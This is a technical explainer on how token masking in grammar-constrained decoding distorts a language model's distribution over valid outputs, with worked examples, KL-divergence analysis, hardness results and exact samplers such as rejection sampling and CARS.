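# How token masking distorts a language model's output distribution, and how sampling methods correct it

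## What is token masking, and what distribution is it meant to give?

Token masking forces a language model's output to obey a formal rule, such as the syntax of a query language or the layout of a data record. At each step, a program checks which tokens would break the rule, and the sampler sets their probability to zero before drawing the next token. Developers use masking when another program has to read the output, since one stray comma can make a data record unreadable. But masking also changes how often each permitted output appears, and researchers have proposed several samplers to correct this. To judge these samplers, we need to define how often each output should appear.

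### Tokens, outputs and constraints

A language model produces text in tokens, short strings from a fixed vocabulary that are often a word or a piece of one. Given the text so far, the model computes a score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard function, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. The sampler draws a token according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats until it draws a special token that ends the text. The probability of a complete output w, made up of the tokens w₁ to wₙ, is therefore the product of the probabilities of its steps:

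P(w) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁…wₙ₋₁)

The bar means "given", and each factor depends on everything before it. This form makes it easy to sample from P, because one pass from left to right produces an output with exactly the right probability. But finding the total probability of all outputs with some property is hard, because it generally requires adding up the probabilities of more outputs than any computer can list.

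A constraint is a yes-or-no rule on complete outputs. vLLM is an open-source program for running language models on servers, and its *Structured Outputs* documentation covers constraints that require the output to be an item from a list, match a character pattern (a regular expression), or follow a JSON schema or a grammar. JSON is a common text format for data, and a schema specifies which fields a record must have and the type of each value. A list of banned words is also a constraint.

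Most research on masking and its side effects uses context-free grammars to define the constraint. A context-free grammar is a set of rules, each of which replaces one placeholder symbol with a sequence of characters and placeholders, regardless of the surrounding symbols. The grammar's language is the set of strings that result from beginning with a start symbol and applying the rules until no placeholders remain. An output satisfies the constraint if it belongs to that language.

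The example grammar for database queries in vLLM's documentation allows only sixteen queries. Each selects one of two columns from one of two tables, on the condition that one of two columns equals 1 or 2. Practical grammars usually contain rules that refer to themselves, so a JSON record can contain another record, which can contain a third. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) cites this kind of nesting as the company's reason for choosing context-free grammars over finite-state machines, a simpler formalism that cannot in general match brackets nested to arbitrary depth.

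### Masked decoding

The constraint applies to complete outputs, but the sampler has to choose one token at a time. A token is therefore permissible if it leaves a valid prefix, which is a partial output that can be continued in at least one way to satisfy the constraint. OpenAI gives the example of a schema for a record with a single numeric field named "value". An opening brace is permissible at the start, as is a token that combines the brace with a quotation mark. Once the text reads `{"val`, an opening brace can no longer come next. The software therefore has to work out the set of permissible tokens again after every token.

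An incremental parser determines what may come next by reading the output as it grows and tracking its position in the grammar. For a regular expression, the parser tracks the current state of a finite automaton, as *Automata-Based Steering of Large Language Models for Diverse Structured Generation* (2025) explains. For a context-free grammar, it also tracks a stack of the structures still open.

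Translating a grammar's rules into tokens is fiddly because token boundaries don't always match the grammar's symbols. One token may finish one symbol and begin the next, and the same string can split into tokens in more than one way. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) gives the example of three opening brackets in a row, which a tokenizer may encode as one, two or three tokens.

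Speed is the other difficulty. *Accelerating Constrained Decoding with Token Space Compression* (2026) considers an Earley parser, a general parser for context-free grammars, that tests every token at every step. In the worst case, the work grows with the size of the vocabulary times the cube of the text's length. Engines avoid most of this work by preparing tables in advance. For each parser state, the engine in *XGrammar-2* (2026) stores which tokens are certain to be accepted, which are certain to be rejected and which are uncertain, then checks only the uncertain ones at run time.

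Masked decoding is sampling with the resulting mask. Write x for the text so far and t for a candidate token. Then masked decoding draws t with probability

M(t | x) = P(t | x) / A(x) if x followed by t is a valid prefix, and 0 otherwise

where A(x), the allowed mass, is the total probability that the model gives to the permitted tokens at that step. Dividing by it makes the remaining probabilities sum to one again. In practice the engine sets the logits of the forbidden tokens to minus infinity and lets the softmax do the rest. The token that ends the text goes through the same check, so the sampler can stop only where the text already satisfies the constraint. Papers call the procedure grammar-constrained decoding or locally constrained decoding.

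*Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) points out a gap in the guarantee. A prefix counts as valid if it has a valid completion of any length, but real systems stop generating after a fixed number of tokens. A decoder could keep opening braces until it hits the limit and produce useless text, even though every step was valid.

A mask that bans words can also act late. If a banned word takes three tokens to spell, the first two are usually harmless on their own, so the mask removes only the third. By then the sampler has already generated an unusual beginning and has to continue from it.

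### Software that masks

OpenAI's launch announcement of August 2024 shows why vendors adopted token masking. In OpenAI's own tests, training alone brought gpt-4o-2024-08-06 to 93% on a benchmark of JSON schemas, and adding masking brought it to 100%. According to OpenAI's current developer guide, *Structured outputs*, the feature covers the company's large language models from GPT-4o onwards, but an output can still fail to match the schema if the model refuses the request or reaches the token limit. With GPT-5, OpenAI also began to accept grammars that developers write themselves, as described in its *GPT-5 New Params and Tools*. Anthropic offers an equivalent feature, generally available on its Claude models up to and including Claude Opus 5.5, and Anthropic's *Structured outputs* attributes the guarantee that outputs match the schema to constrained decoding.

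The best-known open-source engines are Outlines, SynCode and XGrammar, and *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) still names these three as the ones in practical use. XGrammar's use seems to have grown the most. An older version of vLLM's *Structured Outputs* listed Outlines first among its engines, while the current version starts with XGrammar and guidance and mentions Outlines only in passing. A successor to XGrammar came out in January 2026, and *Accelerating Constrained Decoding with Token Space Compression* used it, having found no other engine that could process the paper's more complex grammars. *From Grammar Deltas to Token Masks* (2026) lists two newer engines, llguidance and Formatron, which both build on Earley parsers.

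These engines compete mainly on speed and on the range of grammars they accept, and their sampling rules vary little. Dang and colleagues write that, to the best of their knowledge, Outlines, XGrammar and the OpenAI interface all mask locally, one step at a time, as in the formula above. Any effect masking has on the relative probabilities of valid outputs is therefore probably present in most deployed systems.

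### The target distribution

The standard against which researchers measure masking is the model's own distribution, restricted to valid outputs and rescaled once:

Q(w) = P(w) / Z if w satisfies the constraint, and 0 otherwise

Z is the sum of P(w) over all outputs that satisfy the constraint. It equals the probability that an unconstrained output of the model is valid, so it is also called the acceptance rate. Q divides the probability of every valid output by Z, whereas masked decoding divides by a different allowed mass at each step.

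Two properties make Q the natural choice. For any two valid outputs a and b, Q(a)/Q(b) = P(a)/P(b), because Z cancels. If the model makes one database query three times as likely as another, the target does so too. That seems right, since the constraint carries information about which outputs are admissible and none about which admissible output is better. The other property is that Q has a simple physical meaning. Let the model write freely, throw away every output that breaks the rule, and the outputs that remain follow Q exactly. (This is rejection sampling, which becomes very slow when Z is small.)

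Q is only a standard of fidelity to the model. If the model gives wrong answers more probability than right ones among the valid outputs, Q does too. Q also depends on the prompt and the sampling settings, since both change P. For this reason, Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran all the methods they compared in *The Parser Already Knows* at temperature 1 and without cutting off unlikely tokens, so that the draws followed the model's unmodified probabilities.

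### Five fair bits

A small example shows the gap between M and Q. In *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) devised a grammar over the tokens 0 and 1 that accepts the string 00000 and every five-bit string that starts with 1. They used it with a prompt that asked Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight language model, for a binary string ending in 1. Özgü and colleagues kept the grammar but replaced the model with five tosses of a fair coin, so you can check every number by hand.

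Each of the 32 possible strings then has probability 1/32. One valid string starts with 0 and sixteen start with 1, so there are 17 valid strings and the acceptance rate Z is 17/32. The target gives each valid string (1/32)/(17/32) = 1/17. Masked decoding gives something quite different:

| Output | Model alone (P) | Target (Q) | Masked decoding (M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00000 | 1/32 | 1/17 | 1/2 |
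| Each of the 16 strings that start with 1 | 1/32 | 1/17 | 1/32 |
| Each of the 15 other strings that start with 0 | 1/32 | 0 | 0 |

Masked decoding never produces an invalid string, but it produces 00000 half the time. That is 8.5 times as often as under the target distribution and 16 times as often as any other valid string, even though the model assigns every valid string the same probability.

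### Measuring the distance

To compare samplers on real models, where no such table is possible, researchers mostly use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions R and S over outputs,

KL(R ‖ S) = Σ R(w) log( R(w) / S(w) )

where the sum runs over every output to which R gives positive probability. The value is zero if R and S agree and positive otherwise. It is an average over draws from R, so it reflects above all the outputs that R produces often, and swapping R and S changes the answer. In the five-bit example, with natural logarithms, KL(M ‖ Q) is about 0.75 while KL(Q ‖ M) is about 0.47.

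The difference can be much larger. If a sampler prints 11111 every time, the divergence from the sampler to the target is log 17, or about 2.83. The divergence from the target to the sampler is infinite, because the target gives positive probability to sixteen strings that the sampler never produces. A sampler that covers only part of the valid outputs can therefore have a low divergence in one direction and an infinite one in the other.

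Papers differ in the direction in which they measure the divergence. Park and colleagues measure it from the sampler to the target, and Özgü and colleagues from the target to the sampler, so their figures are not directly comparable. They also use different samples. Park and colleagues draw outputs from the method being tested, while Özgü and colleagues draw 1,000 outputs from the unconstrained model, keep the valid ones and rescale both distributions over that set. This leaves out any valid output missing from the 1,000.

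Park and colleagues face a practical obstacle in that Z, and hence Q, is unknown for a real model. They get around it with a short identity. On valid outputs P(w) = Z × Q(w), so for any sampler R that produces only valid outputs,

KL(R ‖ P) = KL(R ‖ Q) − log Z

The left side can be computed from the model's own probabilities alone, and the term −log Z is the same for every such sampler, so ranking samplers by their divergence from P also ranks them by their divergence from Q. The identity also supports the choice of Q as the target. KL(R ‖ Q) is never negative and is zero only when R equals Q, so of all the distributions confined to valid outputs, Q is the closest to the unconstrained model as measured by KL(R ‖ P). For the five bits, the minimum of KL(R ‖ P) is log(32/17), about 0.63, while masked decoding gives 1.39.

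## Why does masking change the odds among the allowed outputs?

In the five-bit example, masked decoding starts with 0 half the time. Only one of the 17 valid strings starts with 0, so a sampler that followed the target would start with 0 in 1 of 17 draws on average. The mask allows either first bit, and later steps can't correct for choosing 0 too often, because after a 0 the only valid string left is 00000. Choosing the first bit with the right probability requires the exact rule for drawing from the target one token at a time.

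### The exact next-token rule

For a prefix x, let P(x) be the product of the model's token probabilities along it, and let c(x) be the probability that the model, continuing freely from x, ends in a valid output. This second quantity is the expected future validity of x, which Park and colleagues call expected future grammaticality. Under the model, the valid outputs that begin with x have total probability P(x) × c(x). The target divides each valid output's probability by Z, so an output drawn from the target begins with x with probability P(x) × c(x) / Z.

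The same holds for the longer prefix xt, which is x followed by the token t. Dividing the probability for xt by the probability for x gives the chance that t comes next. Z cancels, P(xt)/P(x) is just P(t | x), and what remains is

Q(t | x) = P(t | x) × c(xt) / c(x)

The rule multiplies the model's probability for each token by the expected future validity of the prefix that the token would create, then divides by c(x), the sum of these products over all tokens, so that the results sum to one. Before the first token, c equals the acceptance rate Z, and at the end of a valid output it equals 1. If you multiply the rule's probabilities along a complete valid output, the values of c in between cancel, leaving the correct probability, P(w)/Z.

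In the five-bit example, a first 0 leads to a valid string only if the next four tosses also come up 0, so c(0) is 1/16. After a first 1, every continuation is valid, so c(1) is 1. Under the exact rule, the weights are 1/2 × 1/16 for 0 and 1/2 × 1 for 1, which normalize to probabilities of 1/17 and 16/17.

Masked decoding follows a rule of the same form:

M(t | x) = P(t | x) × v(xt) / A(x)

where v(xt) is 1 if xt is a valid prefix and 0 if it isn't. The only change in the numerator is that v has taken the place of c. Provided the model gives every token at least some probability, c is zero exactly where no valid completion exists, so v is right about the zeros. It replaces every other value of c by 1. Park and colleagues describe masking in this way, as a binary approximation that checks whether a valid ending is possible and ignores how probable it is. In the five-bit example, 1/16 and 1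 both become 1, and the toss stays even.

Computing c would correct the distortion, but this is hard because c is a sum over every continuation of the prefix. Park and colleagues note that the grammar's part of this sum can be broken up by rule, but the model's part can't, because the neural network computes the last token's probability from all the tokens before it.

### Two cases from real models

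*AdapTrack* (Li, Li and Li, 2025) gives an example from code completion. A programmer using version 2.0 of PyTorch, a machine-learning library, wants the rank of a matrix. Older versions had a function for this called `matrix_rank`, which version 2.0 replaces with `linalg.matrix_rank`. The model gives the old name a probability of 57.44% and the new name 19.21%. It gives 0.20% to `matrix_power`, which exists in version 2.0 but does something else. The mask forbids functions that don't exist in version 2.0.

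The token `matrix` passes the check because `matrix_power` and a few other real functions begin with it, and the sampler picks it 60.46% of the time. After `matrix_`, the model assigns 99.59% of its probability to `rank`, which the mask forbids. The allowed tokens share the remaining 0.41%, which rescaling raises to 100%. As a result, masked decoding writes `matrix_power` 57.70% of the time and the correct name 20.12% of the time. Without the mask, the correct name was about 96 times as likely as `matrix_power`, but masking makes `matrix_power` nearly 3 times as likely as the correct name. Li and colleagues calculate that once the sampler accounts for the ban on `matrix_rank`, the probability of starting with `matrix` should drop from 60.46% to 0.55%.

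The same thing happens in ordinary prose. Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023), in *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*, asked for continuations of "The Fed says" without any word longer than five letters. One masked output ran "the cost of a 30-yr fixed mortg" and another cut "inflation" off after "infl". Neither fragment breaks the rule yet. But after "mortg", the model presumably gives little probability to anything except the rest of "mortgage", so c is close to zero there, and the mask still treats the fragment like any other permitted token.

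### The skew in complete outputs

Multiplying the masked rule along a whole output w gives

M(w) = P(w) / L(w)

where L(w) is the product of the allowed masses at every step on the way to w. Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, derive the same formula and call the allowed mass "feasible mass". Since the target is P(w)/Z, the skew of any valid output is

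M(w) / Q(w) = Z / L(w)

Masking produces w too often if L(w) is smaller than Z and too rarely if it is larger. For two valid outputs a and b, masking multiplies the model's odds of a against b by L(b)/L(a). Masking therefore raises an output's odds against the others at each step where the model put most of its probability on forbidden tokens. This is nearly the opposite of what one would want, because the model was least likely to continue toward a valid output at those steps.

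For 00000, the allowed mass is 1 at the first bit and 1/2 at each of the four bits after it, so L is 1/16. Masking therefore raises the string's probability from 1/32 to 1/32 divided by 1/16, which is 1/2. For a string that starts with 1, L is 1 and the probability stays at 1/32. The fifteen invalid strings all begin with 0, so masking moves their total probability of 15/32 to 00000.

*Approximately Aligned Decoding* (Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues, 2024) shows how large this distortion can get with only two tokens. If a model writes A or B twice, each with probability 1/2, and AA is banned, the target distribution gives the three remaining strings 1/3 each, while masked decoding gives AB 1/2 and the other two 1/4 each. If the model instead writes B after A only once in 10,000 times, masked decoding still produces AB half the time, although AB's target probability falls to about 1 in 10,000.

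Masking is exact only if L is the same for every valid output. If the sampler always finishes, that common value must be Z, because otherwise the probabilities wouldn't sum to one. When L varies, its average over masked outputs is still Z, since M(w) × L(w) = P(w) and the sum of P(w) over valid outputs is Z. The same equation is why L(w) can serve as an importance weight that undoes the skew. The distortion therefore depends on how widely L is spread around its average, and low allowed mass doesn't change the odds if it lowers L equally for all valid outputs.

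A simulation by Melcer and colleagues confirms this. Their toy model generates three tokens, each A, B or C with equal probability, and they drew 10,000 masked outputs under various bans. The table shows their measured divergence from the masked outputs to the target, next to the values of Z and L calculated from the formula.

| Banned strings | Acceptance rate Z | L for the valid strings | Measured KL divergence |
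|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 0.0014 |
| AAA | 26/27 | 2/3 for AAB and AAC, 1 for the rest | 0.0075 |
| All that start with A, except AAC | 19/27 | 1/9 for AAC, 1 for the rest | 0.3836 |
| All except AAA, AAB, ABA and BAA | 4/27 | 2/27 to 8/27 | 0.1771 |
| All except AAA and BAA | 2/27 | 2/27 for both | 0.0000 |

The 0.0014 in the top row is sampling noise. The largest skew occurs under a constraint that 70% of free outputs satisfy. The constraint that only 7% satisfy causes no skew, because both valid strings have the same L. A low acceptance rate makes rejection sampling slow, but by itself it doesn't mean that masking is inaccurate.

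### How large the skew can get

The formula for M(w)/Q(w) also gives the KL divergence from masked decoding to the target, which is log Z plus the average of log(1/L) over the outputs of masked decoding. In the five-bit example, half of these outputs have L = 1/16 and the rest have L = 1, so the average is half of log 16. Adding log(17/32) gives the 0.75 found earlier.

If the string is longer, with n bits after the first, and a string starting with 0 must still be all zeros, there are 2ⁿ + 1 valid strings. The target distribution therefore gives the all-zero string a probability of 1/(2ⁿ + 1). Masked decoding still chooses the first bit with even odds, so it produces the all-zero string with probability 1/2, whatever the length.

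| Bits after the first | All-zero string, target | All-zero string, masked | KL(M ‖ Q) | KL(Q ‖ M) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1/17 | 1/2 | 0.75 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 1/1,025 | 1/2 | 2.77 | 0.69 |
| 20 | 1/1,048,577 | 1/2 | 6.24 | 0.69 |

The divergence from masked decoding to the target, KL(M ‖ Q), grows without limit, while the reverse divergence, KL(Q ‖ M), levels off at log 2. KL(Q ‖ M) stays small because draws from the target almost never include the one string whose probability masking inflates. In general, KL(Q ‖ M) can't exceed log(1/Z), however badly masking inflates a few outputs, because M(w) is always at least P(w), which equals Z × Q(w). This holds because every allowed mass is at most 1, so L(w) is too.

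Özgü and colleagues measured KL(Q ‖ M) for masked decoding with the open-weight model Mistral-7B on 14 grammars of bit-vector expressions, a kind of low-level arithmetic formula. The values ranged from 0.006 to 0.522, with nine grammars below 0.12 and the other five above 0.24. Four text-to-SQL queries gave a similar spread, from 0.060 to 0.418. Since all 14 grammars belong to the same benchmark, the size of the skew evidently depends on details of the grammar and the model's tendencies that one couldn't guess from the type of task.

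But the low figures are weaker evidence than they look, because they leave out any valid output missing from the 1,000 free samples. With 20 bits after the first, the all-zero string would almost certainly be missing. The strings that did appear have the same relative odds under masked decoding as under the target, so the measured divergence would be zero, even though half of all masked outputs are the same string. A low score therefore shows only that masking keeps the odds among outputs the model commonly writes. Finding out whether masking also produces many outputs the model rarely writes requires sampling from the masked decoder.

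Besides their binary-string test, Park and colleagues drew 2,000 masked outputs from Mistral-7B for each of 36 problems, then compared the expected probability of an output with the value it should have had. The squared gaps summed to 2.259 over 15 string-manipulation problems, 1.852 over 15 bit-vector problems and 0.109 over 6 parsing problems. The typical gap per problem was therefore about 0.39, 0.35 and 0.13, on a scale from 0 to 1. Park and colleagues acknowledge that six problems are too few to show that masking causes little distortion in parsing, but the gaps on the other two tasks are large.

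### The Mixtral test

When Park and colleagues ran the five-bit test on Mixtral-8x7B, about 90% of its outputs without the mask ended in 1, as prompted, but only 30% did with the mask.

The two percentages aren't quite comparable, since the free strings could have any length. The target would be a fairer comparison, and although Park and colleagues didn't report a sampled figure for it, they explain why that figure should be high. Mixtral starts with 0 or 1 about equally often. After a 0, the grammar allows only 00000, and Mixtral is very unlikely to stop there because the string is supposed to end in 1. In their illustrative probabilities, the first 0 has a probability of 45%, stopping after five zeros has a probability of 10⁻⁸, and 00000 as a whole has a probability of about 2 in 10 billion. The target would therefore almost never produce 00000.

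The first bit probably accounts for only part of the distortion. If about half the masked outputs started with 1, and 30% of all outputs ended in 1, then roughly two fifths of that half still ended in 0. The last bit likely causes the same problem as the first. The mask allows either 0 or 1 in fifth place and then forces the text to stop. The model would give stopping a high probability after a 1 and a very low probability after a 0, but the fifth bit has already been chosen by the time those probabilities are computed.

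### When masking does little harm

If most free outputs are already valid, masking can't change their probabilities much. For any set of valid outputs, masked decoding produces members of the set at least Z times as often as the target does, because M(w) is at least Z × Q(w). Applying the same inequality to the valid outputs outside the set limits how much the set can gain. The set's probability therefore changes by no more than 1 − Z in either direction. In the five-bit example the limit is 15/32, or 0.47, and the actual change for 00000 is 0.44, so the bound can be nearly tight.

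This bound is reassuring for a capable model with a clear prompt. In OpenAI's launch tests, gpt-4o followed the required JSON schema 93% of the time without masking. If unmasked samples follow the schema at that rate, masking shifts the probability of any kind of output by at most 7 percentage points on average. But failures presumably cluster on difficult schemas, where the bound allows much larger shifts.

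The skew is also small if the valid outputs differ only at a few points. As long as all valid outputs share the same prefix, they have the same allowed mass, so it contributes the same factor to every L and cancels from the odds. For example, if every record opens with the same brace and field name, masking causes no skew before the value begins. If the value is a single token from a short list, only the tokens after it can cause a skew.

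Reddy and colleagues seem at first to contradict this. They measure the distance from masked decoding to the free model as KL(M ‖ P), which is the average of log(1/L) over masked outputs. They call this distance the "projection tax" and blame it for wrong answers. In one of their examples, the model must solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 and reply with a record containing only the answer. The model would naturally start with a sentence, so the allowed mass is close to zero for the opening tokens. Masked decoding produces 27, an intermediate result, instead of the correct answer, 14.

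The change in odds described above can hardly explain the wrong answer. The opening tokens are the same for every valid record, so their effect on the odds cancels. A perfect sampler from the target would reach the answer field after the same opening and choose between 27 and 14 with nearly the same odds. The constraint leaves the model no room to work through the problem before answering, and every sampler that aims at the target has this limitation. Any sampler that produces only valid outputs incurs part of the projection tax, −log Z. Reddy and colleagues therefore change the context and keep the sampling rule. Their method has the model write an unconstrained draft first, then fill in the record with that draft in context.

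Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) defend masking in *Constrained Decoding* by proving that it never makes the correct answer less likely than free generation does, or M(w) ≥ P(w). They fix the prompt and the model's reasoning, and assume that the correct answer satisfies the constraint. The inequality holds in the five-bit example, where 11111 has a probability of 1/32 with or without the mask, but the target distribution gives it 1/17. Masking can therefore do better than free generation, where invalid outputs count as failures, and still do worse than a sampler that redistributes the probability of invalid outputs among the valid ones in proportion to their original probabilities.

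### Running out of tokens

So far v has been wrong only where c is small but positive. With a length limit, v can also be 1 where the true value is zero, because an ordinary mask counts valid endings beyond the limit.

Masking can create this problem in a model that never has it otherwise. For example, a model might, inside a bracket, open another with probability 0.3, close one with probability 0.2 and stop with probability 0.5. Without a mask, its outputs are short. The mask forbids stopping while any bracket is open, and rescaling raises the other two probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4. The number of open brackets then tends to grow. By a standard result on random walks, once the sampler has opened its first bracket, it has a one in three chance of never closing them all, however large the token budget.

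Dang and colleagues measured how often the token limit causes invalid outputs. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 1,000 function-calling tasks with a budget of 128 tokens. With masked decoding, 95.26% to 95.40% of the JSON outputs satisfied the constraint, as did 98.12% to 99.20% of the calls in a Python-like syntax. These runs used 4 or 16 parallel partial outputs with reweighting, so plain masking alone might have performed differently. A failure rate of almost 5% is high for a technique meant to guarantee validity. Dang and colleagues remove these failures with a mask that respects the token budget. This corrects the entries of v that were wrongly set to 1, but the mask still treats every prefix that can finish within the budget as equally promising, so the output distribution remains skewed.

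### An older problem: label bias

Researchers met the same problem long before large language models, in models that label sequences, such as those that mark each word of a sentence as a noun or a verb. Some of these models worked from left to right and, at each step, gave the possible next labels probabilities that summed to one. All the probability that reached a label therefore had to pass to its successors, even if the next word fitted none of them. If a label had only one possible successor, that successor received all of it, whatever the word was. The 2001 paper that introduced conditional random fields named this the label bias problem. According to the online tutorial *The Label Bias Problem*, at worst such a model completely ignores the current observation when it predicts the next label.

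In the five-bit example, the first 0 is like a label with only one successor. The model starts with 0 half the time, and the mask then forces the output to be 00000, even though the model assigns each further 0 a probability of only one half.

A conditional random field avoids the bias by scoring whole label sequences and dividing once by the total, as the target does with Z. In 2016, Andor and colleagues compared this approach, called global normalisation, with local normalisation, which rescales at each step, in neural parsers. Rescaling at each step can still be correct. The exact rule for Q does it, using c to account for the rest of the output before the sampler chooses a token. In a simple conditional random field, scores depend only on neighbouring labels, so a program can compute the total efficiently. A language model's probabilities depend on the entire prefix, so a program can't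 compute the total the same way.

Lew and colleagues applied the distinction to language models in 2023, calling it global versus local constraint following. They pointed out that conditioning a model on a constraint shifts probability toward early tokens that make the constraint easier to satisfy later, which masking can't do. In 2024, Park and colleagues named the missing factor and introduced ASAp, an algorithm that learns it from earlier samples. They also formalized the bias for grammars and list its discovery among their contributions, but Lew and colleagues had described it a year earlier.

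## Can the conditioned distribution be sampled exactly?

Rejection sampling can sample the conditioned distribution exactly. The model generates outputs without masking until one satisfies the constraint. If the constraint is strict, millions of attempts can fail first.

### Rejection sampling

Each attempt produces a given valid output w with probability P(w) and fails with probability 1 − Z. The probability that w is the first valid output is therefore

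P(w) + (1 − Z) × P(w) + (1 − Z)² × P(w) + … = P(w) / Z

which is Q(w). The proof requires only a program that can check complete outputs, so rejection sampling also works for rules that no incremental parser can follow, such as "this code passes its tests".

The average number of attempts per accepted sample is 1/Z (Loula, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025, *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*). In the five-bit example, this is 32/17, or about 1.9. If one output in a million is valid, the average is a million attempts, and there is a 37% chance that the first million all fail. Z can easily be small for long outputs. If the model puts 5% of its probability on forbidden tokens at every step, an output of 100 tokens has a 0.6% chance of being valid.

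For a sampler that matches the target, the earlier identity for KL(R ‖ P) reduces to KL(Q ‖ P) = −log Z, so the average number of attempts grows exponentially with the KL divergence from the target to the free model. Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024) draw the same connection in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*.

Two changes can reduce the computation. With an incremental parser, the sampler can abandon an attempt at the first token that makes a valid completion impossible, which saves tokens but doesn't reduce the number of attempts. Describing the constraint in the prompt often raises Z, but it also changes P, so the sampler then draws exactly from a different target distribution.

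### Why the exact next-token rule is out of reach

The exact next-token rule would produce a valid output on every attempt, but it requires computing the expected future validity c, a sum over all possible continuations. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) gives an example: finding the probability that a text of fixed length ends in "love" requires summing over practically every sequence that could come before it. Llama 3.1's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens allows about 10¹⁰² sequences of 20 tokens.

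A huge number of terms doesn't always make a sum hard. In a Markov model, the next token depends only on the one before it. Suppose the constraint is a finite automaton that reads one token at a time, and outputs have a fixed length. To find c, one then needs to know only the last token a, the automaton's state s and the number k of tokens still to come:

cₖ(s, a) = Σ P(b | a) × cₖ₋₁(s′, b)

The sum runs over all tokens b, and s′ is the state the automaton enters from s when it reads b. When no tokens are left, c is 1 if the automaton accepts and 0 if it doesn't. A program can use dynamic programming to work backwards from there, computing each value once and reusing it for every prefix that ends in the same situation. The amount of computation then grows with the length of the output instead of the number of possible outputs.

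Each coin flip in the five-bit example is fair and independent of the earlier flips, so the calculation is even shorter. After a first 0, c halves with each remaining bit. With 20 bits after the first, there are more than two million strings, but the calculation takes only 21 steps.

A neural language model's next-token probabilities depend on the whole prefix. Two unfinished JSON records can end in the same word and leave the parser in the same state, yet one may be in a sentence that is nearly over and the other in one that has barely started. If the record has to close within ten tokens, the two prefixes have different values of c, so a program can't reuse one value for the other. Some methods therefore run the recursion on a hidden Markov model that approximates the language model, which gives an approximate c.

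### A hardness result

Pachet and Roy (2026) prove in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* that no algorithm, even one that avoids listing the sum's terms, can efficiently compute Z for every model unless a large family of counting problems can also be solved efficiently. They assume that the model has a short description and that a program can compute each next-token probability exactly, as a fraction, in polynomial time. The only constraint is that the output has a given length, including the end token. Under these conditions, computing Z is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly.

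The proof builds a model from a logical formula with m variables, each of which can be true or false. The model first writes m fair random bits, one for each variable. If these values make the formula true, the model ends the text. Otherwise it writes a filler token and then ends. An output has length m + 1 exactly when its bits satisfy the formula, so

Z = (number of satisfying assignments) / 2ᵐ

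For the formula "v₁ or v₂", three of the four assignments satisfy it, so Z is 3/4. Being able to compute Z for every such model would make it possible to count the satisfying assignments of any formula, which is #P-hard. A finite automaton can check the length of an output, so the difficulty comes entirely from the model.

This is a worst-case result about exact computation. It doesn't show that c is hard to compute for a particular model and grammar, or that c can't be estimated well. It also leaves open whether some other model could sample from the target one token at a time without anyone computing Z.

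Kim and colleagues show that some target distributions have no fast left-to-right model, assuming P ≠ NP, the standard conjecture that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but not quick to find. They construct a model that writes a puzzle followed by a proposed solution, with a constraint that accepts only correct solutions. Under the target distribution, a puzzle has positive probability only if it has a solution. With a fast left-to-right model of the target, we could quickly tell whether any given puzzle has a solution by checking the probability the model gives it. The assumption rules out such a model, so no amount of fine-tuning could produce one.

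Rejection sampling is still possible despite both results because it does not require c. But in Pachet and Roy's construction, if only one assignment satisfies the formula, rejection sampling takes 2ᵐ attempts on average. The useful question is how many of these failed attempts a sampler can avoid while remaining exact.

### Rejection that remembers invalid prefixes

*Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (Parys, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) introduces CARS, a method that reduces the number of failed attempts. CARS keeps a tree of prefixes that have no valid completion. At each step of an attempt, the parser lists every token that would break the constraint, and CARS adds the resulting prefixes to the tree, whether or not the attempt succeeds. These additions take effect only from the next attempt, so the current one can still fail.

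For each prefix x in the tree, CARS stores r(x), the probability that the model, continuing freely from x, avoids everything recorded so far. This is 0 for a recorded invalid prefix and 1 for a prefix with no recorded failures beyond it. In between, r(x) is the sum of P(t | x) × r(xt) over all tokens t. The next attempt draws token t with probability

P(t | x) × r(xt) / r(x)

This is the exact next-token rule with r in place of c. Since r counts everything that CARS hasn't yet ruled out, it is never smaller than c, and it approaches c as the tree grows.

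Multiplying these probabilities along a complete valid output w shows why the samples remain exact. The intermediate values of r cancel and leave P(w)/r₀, where r₀ is the value for the empty prefix. No valid output begins with a recorded prefix, so the original probability of every valid output is divided by the same r₀. Once CARS discards the failures, the valid outputs follow Q. This is true whatever the tree contains at the start of an attempt, so every accepted sample is exact, including the first. The acceptance rate is Z/r₀, which can only rise as CARS records more prefixes.

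In the five-bit example, recording 01 removes a quarter of the total probability and raises the acceptance rate from 17/32 to 17/24. The table continues until no invalid strings remain.

| Recorded prefixes | Probability left (r₀) | Acceptance rate | Chance of starting with 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 17/32 | 1/2 |
| 01 | 3/4 | 17/24 | 1/3 |
| 01, 001 | 5/8 | 17/20 | 1/5 |
| 01, 001, 0001 | 9/16 | 17/18 | 1/9 |
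| 01, 001, 0001, 00001 | 17/32 | 1 | 1/17 |

A single attempt can fill in several rows. If the model writes 00101, CARS records both 01 and 001, since the model passed the point where it could have written 01. If the model writes 00000, CARS records all four prefixes, even though the attempt succeeded. An older method, adaptive rejection sampling, would record only 001 in the first case and nothing in the second.

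CARS has to wait until the next attempt to block the forbidden tokens it finds. If it blocked them immediately, every attempt would succeed, but the samples would have the same skew as in masked decoding. ASAp, the algorithm of Park and colleagues, stores similar information but always returns a valid output, and Parys and colleagues identify this as the reason its samples are distorted before it converges.

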